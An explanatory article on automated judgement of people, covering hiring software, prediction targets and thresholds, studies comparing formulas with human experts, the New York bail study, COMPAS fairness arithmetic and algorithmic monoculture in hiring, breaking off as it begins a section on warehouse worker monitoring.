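# Automated judgement of people: work, privacy, social worth and who gets a say

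## What happens when a machine judges a person?

Automated judgement is the use of software to assess a person's merit, risk or traits, or what they deserve. The software can be a fixed formula that a clerk could work out on paper, a statistical model fitted to thousands of old cases, or a language model, the technology behind chatbots, which takes in a CV and returns a written opinion. Employers use such systems to sort applications, lenders to approve loans, schools to mark essays, courts to help decide who waits for trial in jail, and welfare offices to check claims. The organisation that uses a system to judge people is its deployer. A separate company, the vendor, often built it. The person judged usually had no part in choosing the system and may not know it exists.

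Most of the later disputes about fairness, reasons or appeals stem from a few early steps that applicants rarely see. A job application illustrates these steps well.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for a sales job and wants software to find the good ones. Software cannot search for "good" directly, so someone has to choose a measurable outcome, called the target variable, to stand in for the quality the company cares about. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer in roughly this position. The employer wants personable people but has no clear way to measure that. It uses sales figures instead because they are easier to monitor, so a "good" applicant becomes one with high predicted sales.

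Another employer would pick a different measure of a good employee. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions rarely being late. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) considers a firm that uses the performance reviews it already has on file, although these record a manager's opinion. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), developers of hiring tools built on cognitive tests often ask the employer to identify current staff it considers good, then look for applicants who resemble them. Each measure could produce a different shortlist from the same 1,000 people.

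Next, a model learns from past cases. The vendor or the deployer collects records of earlier employees' schooling, previous jobs, test answers and sales on the job. An algorithm finds the weighting of schooling, jobs and answers that best predicts sales. If people with gaps between jobs sold less in the old records, the model may lower a person's score for having a gap, without anyone having to decide that it should.

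The system takes the new applicant's details and produces a score. The score affects her only when the company applies a threshold, rejecting applicants who score below it and offering interviews to those above. A person may review each result before the email goes out, review only the applicants above the threshold, or review none of them.

Real recruitment software has more stages than this, and it can exclude people at any of them. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) describe a chain in which the software turns the employer's request into a list of requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates, filters it, ranks the rest, judges each case and takes or proposes an action. Early errors limit every later stage, since even a perfect ranking cannot bring back a qualified person whom the search never retrieved. In their example of a search for a senior engineer,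 the software can reject an applicant before anyone has judged her ability, because it has silently turned a preference into a requirement or treated missing information about a work permit as a "no".

### Why the threshold is a value judgement

In this invented example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, though the arithmetic works the same way with other numbers. The model is decent but imperfect, and the company can set the cutoff in one of two places.

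| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 250 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 140 | 180 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 110 | 220 |

Both columns use the same model and the same applicants. Loosening the threshold saves 40 suitable people from rejection and lets through 110 more unsuitable ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how many needless interviews, *k*, count as much as one wrongful rejection. Measured in needless interviews, the errors total 60*k* + 110 under the strict threshold and 20*k* + 220 under the loose one, so the loose one is better whenever *k* is above 2.75. Data about applicants can't determine *k*, because it depends on how much a lost chance of a job matters compared with an hour of a recruiter's time. A deployer makes that judgement when it sets the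 threshold, even if it never discusses the question.

The company pays for the interviews, but the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrongful rejection. If the company has only five posts to fill, 140 suitable candidates are more than it needs, and the strict threshold may be sensible from its point of view. It will also meet the 110 unsuitable candidates at interview and complain about them, but it will probably never identify the 60 suitable candidates it rejected. This is likely to push thresholds up over time.

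A better model would improve both columns, but unless it made no errors somebody would still have to choose between them.

### Measuring, predicting and evaluating

Counting the words a typist produces in an hour is measurement. Saying whether she will stay for a year is prediction, which anyone can check a year later. Saying whether she is a good colleague is evaluation, which depends on what colleagues owe each other and can't be settled by waiting. Deployers mostly want evaluations, but the software can only produce measurements or predictions, and it is easy to accept one of these and still call it an evaluation.

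*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 47 systems that predict something about individuals and base decisions on the prediction. For eight of them, it compares what the system is meant to find with what it predicts. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to find child maltreatment, and it predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care, or referred to the authorities several times, within two years. The lender Upstart looks for creditworthiness and predicts repayment or future salary. Navigate, a tool for universities, is meant to identify students at risk of dropping out, and at some universities it predicts whether a student will still be enrolled the next autumn.

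Some of these targets are quite close to what they are meant to measure. Foster placements and referrals are further off, because they record what officials and neighbours did about a family. Arrest is a flawed stand-in for crime for the same reason. Passi and Barocas point out that this flaw is hard to catch because the developer tests the model on records with the same labels as the training data. A model that has learned to predict arrests therefore scores well at predicting "crime", and the difference doesn't show up in the performance figures.

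CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports a survey in which 51% of employers used AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as people who change jobs often or have gaps in their careers. A career gap is a measurement, but "risky" sounds like a prediction. The label doesn't specify what the risk is, and a busy recruiter will likely read it as a verdict on the person.

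When a prediction target is a bad stand-in for the stated goal, that is sometimes an oversight, but sometimes the deployer wanted exactly what the target measures. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, discusses an algorithm that a healthcare system used to pick patients for extra care. The developers had predicted healthcare costs instead of healthcare needs, and because black patients received less care for the same illness, the algorithm underrated how much they would benefit. The usual account treats this as a mistake, but the chapter adds that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target was accurate and the problem was the goal. Passi and Barocas describe a similar case from university admissions, where the predictions could be excellent and the goal still objectionable. A university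 can predict how large a discount would sway each applicant. Splitting one $20,000 scholarship for a poor student into four for wealthier students, who will pay the rest of their fees, brings in an extra $240,000 over four years.

Passi spent six months inside a corporate data science team, and the resulting study follows a car loan project in which the team kept redefining the problem as it learned what data it had. The team rarely weighed the ethics of a definition explicitly. Still, a named target has an advantage over a committee's instincts because outsiders can argue with it. The textbook chapter cites research on American housing authorities, whose hand-made priority rules put veterans ahead of households with very high rents, mostly without a recorded reason. Having to write down a single target would have made it harder for an authority to leave its reasons vague.

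### Rules, statistical models and language models

How open a system is to that kind of argument depends a good deal on how it works.

With hand-written rules, people set the criteria and a computer applies them. For example, a benefits office codes its eligibility policy, or an employer automatically rejects everyone without a particular licence. The computer treats equal cases equally, which is a real improvement over tired officials. But the programmer may misread the policy or guess at what it leaves out, and the form has no place for circumstances its designers did not foresee. In one American system for allocating home carers, an assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient was an amputee.

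A statistical model gets its weights from data. Some models learn to imitate past human verdicts. An essay grader trained on teachers' marks may learn to reward sophisticated vocabulary because it goes with high marks. Its scores may then match the teachers' most of the time, even though it doesn't check whether the argument holds together. Other models learn to predict an outcome, as when a college ranks applicants by the grades they are expected to get. Both kinds of model have a fixed target, which a critic can identify and argue is the wrong one.

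When a language model scores applicants, nobody chooses a target variable. The deployer supplies a CV, a job description and an instruction, perhaps to rate the fit out of 100 and explain the rating. The standard for a "good fit" comes from the model's general training and the wording of the instruction, so there may be no definite answer to what the score predicts. To find out whether high scorers do well in the job, the deployer would have to follow them up itself.

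A language model's explanation of its verdict can also mislead. In a weighted formula, the weights are the reason for the score, but a language model's stated reasons are more generated text and may not be the ones that affected the verdict. A rejected applicant who relies on them could spend months fixing something that had no effect. Zhao and Wei also warn of persuasive recommendations whose decisive claim has no source in the candidate's documents, and of models that fill out a thin CV with plausible guesses that are then taken as facts about the candidate.

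Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026. Its investigators posted ten identical job listings and sent each one an identical CV. The scores differed, and on Talenteria they differed enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. A hand-written rule may have other faults, but it gives the same CV the same result each time. CVs that ChatGPT had written from the wording of the job advertisement scored higher than human-written ones, even though they named no employer or university. Talenteria advertises its use of ChatGPT for initial screening, but the investigators could not establish how much of the scoring ChatGPT does, so the fault may not lie with language models as such. Two platforms are also a small sample.

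### Whether a human decides

A solely automated decision is made without meaningful human involvement and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the loss of a job opportunity. In decision support, software produces a score or recommendation and a human formally decides. The law attaches different duties to the two, but exactly where it draws the line between them is much disputed.

Organisations often cannot tell whether their tools support human decisions or make decisions alone. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely making solely automated decisions. Most of the employers had thought of their tools as decision support, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers volunteered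 to talk and the regulator did not audit them, which could bias the findings in either direction, though firms that volunteer are probably not the most careless.

The example above shows how the confusion arises. Under the strict threshold, a recruiter reads 250 applications and chooses among them, so to the recruiter this is a human decision with some help from software. Nobody reads the other 750, so the same workflow can be decision support for the applicants who pass the threshold and a solely automated decision for those who fail.

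### How common it is

SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among very large organisations, 60% used it in HR, so the share of applicants who encounter such a system is presumably higher than the share of employers who have one. Much of this use is routine, like scheduling interviews. 56% said they do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed, which suggests that few check applicants' scores against their later performance.

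Companies that sell CV-writing services publish much higher numbers. Resume.org's August 2025 survey, as reported by HR Dive, found that 57% of companies used AI in hiring, and that only 26% of those required human oversight of every rejection. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* draws on the company's March 2026 survey of 1,000 American HR employees. In that survey 73% used AI in hiring decisions and, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% had it reject applicants before any human review. Yet only 6% of hiring managers in a 2026 Resume Genius survey let AI advance or reject people with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The 65% and 6% figures come from different questions, the companies selling CV services have an interest in worried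 applicants, and if the British regulator is right, many respondents do not know the answer. SHRM's 27% is the safer figure for adoption, but none of these sources gives a reliable figure for the share of rejections that no human sees.

There is even less data on how widely automated judgement is used in lending, welfare and education, and most of it covers single systems. Wang and colleagues reported in about 2023 that Upstart claimed to fully automate over 75% of its loan decisions. They also describe a Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm, in use from 2013, that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, so a single system can affect many people without changing any adoption rate. For comparison, 20.0% of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the European Union's data portal, data.europa.eu. These figures cover AI used for any purpose but exclude simple rule-based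 software, which has been used to reject people for decades.

### What a person might want a say in

A person might want a say in whether a machine assesses her at all, in her individual result, and in the system's design, meaning its target variable, data and threshold.

Someone can hold one of these wishes and not another. In a YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* in August 2026, 64% of Britons rejected the use of AI to filter job applications, while earlier ICO research had found that people were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering. The wording probably explains some of the difference. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) is more informative because its participants, 1,919 American job seekers, had to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems.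 The option of a human assessor from the start raised the chance that they picked a system by 13 percentage points, and human re-review after a rejection raised it by 16. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, and having a human make the decision raised it by about the same amount. An independent bias audit added only 7 points. The choices were hypothetical and none of the safeguards came with a drawback, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The audit was the only feature that concerned the system's design, and it gave applicants no say in that design, since an auditor only checks for bias while the deployer still picks the target and sets the threshold.

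## Are machines better judges of people than people are?

The job seekers who compared imaginary hiring systems valued a large cut in wrongful rejections about as much as having a human make the decision. If software makes fewer mistakes than recruiters, judges and admissions officers, rejecting it also harms the people whom a human misjudges but the software would have judged correctly. Researchers began comparing human judgement with formulas in the 1920s, using formulas they could work out by hand.

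### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison of this kind when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

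In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies comparing the two methods. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally. In statistical prediction, also called mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure combines them the same way every time. After a later correction to one study, the statistical method did as well as the experts or better in all of them, although the experts often had more information. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors interviewed new students and read their test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page form about their lives. A formula using only the school record and an aptitude test predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

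By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were more accurate in the remaining eight, which had no obvious feature in common. Ties arguably favour the formula too, since it usually costs less than expert judgement. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

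The most directly relevant evidence for employers and universities is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues that covers 17 studies. Predictions made by formula had an average correlation of 0.44 with actual job performance, compared with 0.28 for predictions by experts who knew the job and had at least roughly the same information. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in job performance and the experts' predictions for about 8%. Formulas were no more accurate than experts on two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for overfitting, which is the tendency of a formula to fit the data that produced it better than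 it fits new data.

Most of these formulas were simple sums or regressions, so they are an outdated guide to what software can do. They are still informative about people, because people have changed less than software has.

### Noise

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary, they cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Managers tend not to notice such variation. According to a review on Econlib, the three asked 828 executives how much they expected similar experts to differ, and the usual answer was 10%. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks, the median difference was 55%.

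Some of this is level noise, meaning that one judge is harsher than another overall. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* also describes occasion noise, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, and pattern noise, where individuals react differently to particular cases. A firm could correct for a harsh recruiter by adding points to everyone she scores. Pattern noise is harder to correct because she may be harsher than her colleagues only with people who change jobs often.

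Noise matters for accuracy because the average squared error of a set of judgements is the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing a court date is 30%. If judges' estimates average 30% but typically stray by 20 points, they have no bias and an average squared error of 400. A formula that always gives an estimate of 40% has a bias of 10 points but no noise, so its squared error is only 100.

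Kuncel and colleagues describe research showing that a formula fitted to an expert's past verdicts predicts outcomes in new cases better than the expert does. The formula contains only the expert's usual weighting of the facts, applied consistently. Experts depart from that weighting for reasons that are presumably sometimes good, but on average the departures add almost nothing to accuracy.

This argument has two limits. If a widely used formula underrates an applicant, every firm that uses it will give them the same low score, whereas an applicant who meets a harsh recruiter may find a kinder one at the next firm. The argument also applies only to consistent software. The recruitment platforms that gave identical CVs different scores in Privacy International's test were noisy too, so an employer can't assume that buying software removes the noise.

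### The bail study

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City records of about 750,000 defendants and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions.

Comparing a model's decisions with a judge's is hard because outcomes exist only for the people the judge released, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails him and releases the other, who causes no trouble. Only the second man's outcome enters the data, so a model trained on it predicts that people with this file are safe and recommends releasing both. Its measured accuracy will look fine because there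 is no outcome for the jailed man that would reveal the mistake. Employers have the same problem with applicants they turned down, and lenders with loans they refused.

One way to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released is to compare lenient and strict judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model is used to pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known and can be compared with those of the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 have bad outcomes, the model chose better than the strict judge.

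In one simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime fell too, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The gains were possible partly because judges misread extreme cases, releasing almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

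Someone who loses a job while in jail because a judge overestimated the danger they posed has a real complaint against a court that refuses to use such a model. Still, the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so it has to estimate how they would have behaved, which the comparison of lenient and strict judges does not require. In the main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were meant to consider under New York law. The policy was also only simulated. In a courtroom a judge can overrule the score, and the simulation does not measure how well judges would decide with the score in front of them.

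### Letting software hold the interview

In the older studies, people and formulas worked from facts somebody had already collected. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. The largest recent hiring experiment instead had software collect the information and people judge it.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies. About 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines were randomly assigned an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview together with a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

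Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. In the paper's August 2025 version, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) give the rates as 9.73% and 8.70%, a difference of about one offer per 100 applicants. The share of all applicants who started work rose by 18%, and the share still employed after a month rose by 17%. Much of that increase came from the extra offers. But among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were also 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

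The firm's own recruiters had expected otherwise, with about 60% predicting that AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and reports of gender discrimination were less common with it (3.30%) than with human recruiters (5.98%). However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases.

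The applicants who picked the AI interviewer had lower test scores on average, which gives employers a reason to treat the choice as evidence about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, if employers use the choice this way, letting applicants choose leaves the weaker ones worse off than assigning interviewers at random.

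The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most, and the study avoids the selective-labels problem because the comparison covers everyone who applied, hired or not. However, it doesn't show that AI judges people better, because recruiters made the assessments in both groups. It may not even show that AI is the better interviewer, because recruiters in the human group assessed interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group assessed interviews they had taken no part in. Some of the benefit could come from that separation, which a firm could also get by having one recruiter interview and another decide. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

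Other recent experiments point the same way with less certainty. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports two trials at a recruitment platform where some shortlists drew on AI interviews and others on CVs alone. Candidates shortlisted using AI interviews passed a final human interview more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one trial and 20 in the other. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the true effects could be close to zero or twice as large. The final interview result was also another recruiter's judgement, which may not match how well people do the job.

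The AI interview improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose CVs contain the least information. This suggests that newer software helps partly by collecting facts that nobody had before. To provide them, candidates must now sit through an interview that costs the employer very little to hold.

### How predictable are people?

A machine can judge people better than a human does and still judge them poorly. The formulas in Kuncel and colleagues' review left about four fifths of the variation in job performance unexplained, though some of that is due to flaws in the supervisors' ratings used to measure performance.

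The best-known test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The organisers scored the entries against outcomes they had withheld. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A basic model using four variables chosen by a specialist did almost as well.

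The contest ran in 2017 with a small training set of a few thousand families, so today's methods might well do better, but they can't recover information the data lacks. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024) and concluded that many such outcomes will stay hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. How a child does at school may depend on an accident or a helpful neighbour that a survey completed years earlier would not have recorded.

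In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them on that basis. They argue that the objections apply to all eight systems they examined closely, and that redesigning the systems would not easily resolve them. One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a defendant is likely to miss a court date, the court could jail her, or it could send her a reminder and pay her bus fare. A model trained on people who got no reminder can't predict how she would respond to one.

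Another objection is that the people a system judges differ from those in its training data. Kuncel and colleagues answered a version of this in 2013. They argued that what makes someone good at a job has changed little over the decades, and that simple formulas still predict well when their weights are somewhat off. This is more reassuring for a formula with few inputs, used for a stable job, than for a complex model that a vendor trained in one city and sold to another.

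Most of these objections also count against a human who makes the same prediction. A recruiter can't foresee accidents either, and her experience also comes from past applicants. So the objections mainly concern whether to decide by prediction at all, which depends on the decision. A judge at a bail hearing must decide what to do with the defendant, and any choice rests partly on a guess about the future, so a better guess is useful. A university, though, can offer tutoring to everyone without predicting who will drop out. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq treats machine decisions as plausible only where officials make decisions in large numbers and have enough past data to predict from. That includes bail, hiring and welfare, but excludes much of what courts settle at trial.

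### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

Even a good tool, used where prediction is appropriate, misjudges some people. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court barred judges from treating it as the deciding factor. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since around 60% of high scorers in each group reoffended.

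Both sets of figures were right, and an invented example shows how they could be. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
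| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would not have reoffended. Someone who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though the tool is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this follows from a formula:

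FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The reoffenders the tool catches make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. At a PPV of 60%, that ratio is 2/3. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. For group A that is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40%, and for group B 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10%.

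If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both. If the tool caught 90% of reoffenders in each group and 90% of its flags were right, the false positive rates would drop to 10% and 2.5%. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but the ratio between the two rates would stay at four to one until the tool made no false positives at all.

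Suppose instead that the tool caught 60% of reoffenders in both groups and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless people in both. In group A it would flag 300 reoffenders and 50 others, so 86% of its flags would be right, compared with 60% in group B. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag more seriously for a defendant from group A, which is not what people who ask for equal treatment want. The court could also set a higher threshold for group A, but then two people with the same predicted risk would be treated differently because of their group, and more of group A's reoffenders would go free, often to live among neighbours from the same group.

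The reoffending rates are open to dispute because arrests are a flawed measure of crime. If the police watch group A more closely, part of the gap between 500 and 200 comes from the difference in policing.

The formula applies equally to human judges, so none of this favours them over machines. A judge whose suspicions were right equally often in both groups, and who caught the same share of reoffenders in each, would also wrongly suspect 40% of harmless people in one group and 10% in the other. A court can at least calculate these rates for software before adopting it.

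Which error rate the court should equalise depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are jailed, a false positive takes away a harmless person's freedom, and there is a strong case for protecting harmless people in both groups equally. If they are offered drug treatment, a missed case may be the worse mistake. A more accurate tool is better for both groups, but we can't tell from its accuracy which of its remaining errors are fair.

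## How is work judged by machines, and with what effects?

An employer can use software to judge a person when she applies, on every shift she works, and when deciding whether to keep her, whereas a court may use a risk score once or twice in a case. Using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers once they have the job is called algorithmic management. At each stage, the software measures a different proxy for what the employer cares about.

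### Screening

The vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, it used the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer, and trained an algorithm to tell them apart from random people in its database. Applicants who played like the existing staff scored above 0.5 and were recommended. Pymetrics was therefore using similarity to current staff, as measured by the games, as a proxy for being good at the job.

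Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed one vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. There were about 2,400 applications per position, so a recruiter was unlikely to review the rejected ones.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. Under the four-fifths rule used by American regulators, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The overall ratio here was 90%, but the rule applies to each job separately. At 10.6% of positions with enough data, the selection rate for black applicants fell below the limit by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of applications from black applicants went to positions like these. The games involved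 no names or schools, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the exact shares are uncertain.

An employer that screens CVs with a language model is judging text that a language model may also have written. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compared 2,245 CVs that people wrote before such tools were common with equivalent CVs from language models, and found that models can favour their own writing. Privacy International had also seen CVs written by ChatGPT score higher, but this experiment is more troubling because the candidates were otherwise equivalent. An applicant could gain an advantage simply by using the same model as the employer.

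Some hiring models learn from records of recruiters' past behaviour. Zhao and Wei point out that these records don't distinguish between whether a candidate was qualified, whether she was interested and whether anyone saw her profile. None of the 40 works they examined in detail established that software can safely make the final hiring decision.

### When many employers use the same tool

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same tool with the same threshold, the chance is 30%, because the tool gives her the same result every time. Suitable applicants average three wrongful rejections in both cases, but independent mistakes give most of them a few each, while the shared tool rejects 30% of them ten times and the rest never.

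Real hiring falls somewhere in between. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000, although that baseline is rough because some positions are stricter than others. Some of the 4% may also have been weak candidates whom ten separate recruiters would have turned down. Still, when Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got at least one recommendation. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

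In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider whether this wrongs anyone, starting with a single employer. They call a decision arbitrary when the rule behind it serves the employer's own aims badly. For example, a model might reject graduates of a particular college because the few in its training data happened to be poor employees. They argue that one employer using such a rule loses good staff but does not wrong the applicants it rejects, because it has no duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone for her race does wrong her, for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

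They judge the same rule differently when it keeps someone out of most jobs in a field, because this limits that person's life so much that it needs a justification. Helping employers gives an accurate rule at least a weak justification, which may still not be enough, but an arbitrary rule has none.

Their remedy is for employers to choose between models at random for each decision, so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere. Several models are often about equally accurate but make different mistakes. If one wrongly rejects only Alice and another wrongly rejects only Juan, choosing at random gives both a chance somewhere, and employers lose little or nothing. This deliberately restores some of the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors want to remove. More competition between vendors might not be enough, because vendors that train on the same data can make the same mistakes.

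Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work. If 90 firms with one job each rank the same 100 candidates identically, the first firm hires its favourite, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Ten people are left without a job, the same number as if each firm had its own ranking. Even with different rankings, if each firm has a different favourite, someone whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single ranking determines who gets hired. They accept that a variety of algorithms can draw on more information than a single one, and that it encourages employers to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate.

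If firms fill the same number of jobs, the reply is convincing about how many people miss out, but less so about who misses out over time. A shared tool that ranks someone near the bottom this year will probably do so again next year, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Randomising would mean hiring worse staff if the ranking accurately identified the least suitable people. But even good formulas leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained, so much of a low ranking may be bad luck, and there is a good case for not giving the same people that bad luck every time.

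American courts are now considering whether applicants can hold a shared vendor responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the company whose software screened him, rather than the employers that turned him down. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that the court granted preliminary certification of a nationwide age-discrimination collective. This allows other applicants to join the claim, but it does not settle whether the software discriminated. A win for Mobley would not necessarily help someone whom a tool rejects everywhere for an arbitrary reason, because discrimination law protects people only on particular grounds, such as age or race.

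### Monitoring and rating

The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes in detail how Amazon monitors its warehouse workers. The committee's majority staff wrote it under Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of the company. They relied heavily on 135 interviews with workers who had come forward, and whose experiences may therefore be worse than average. But the staff also had some of Amazon's internal documents.

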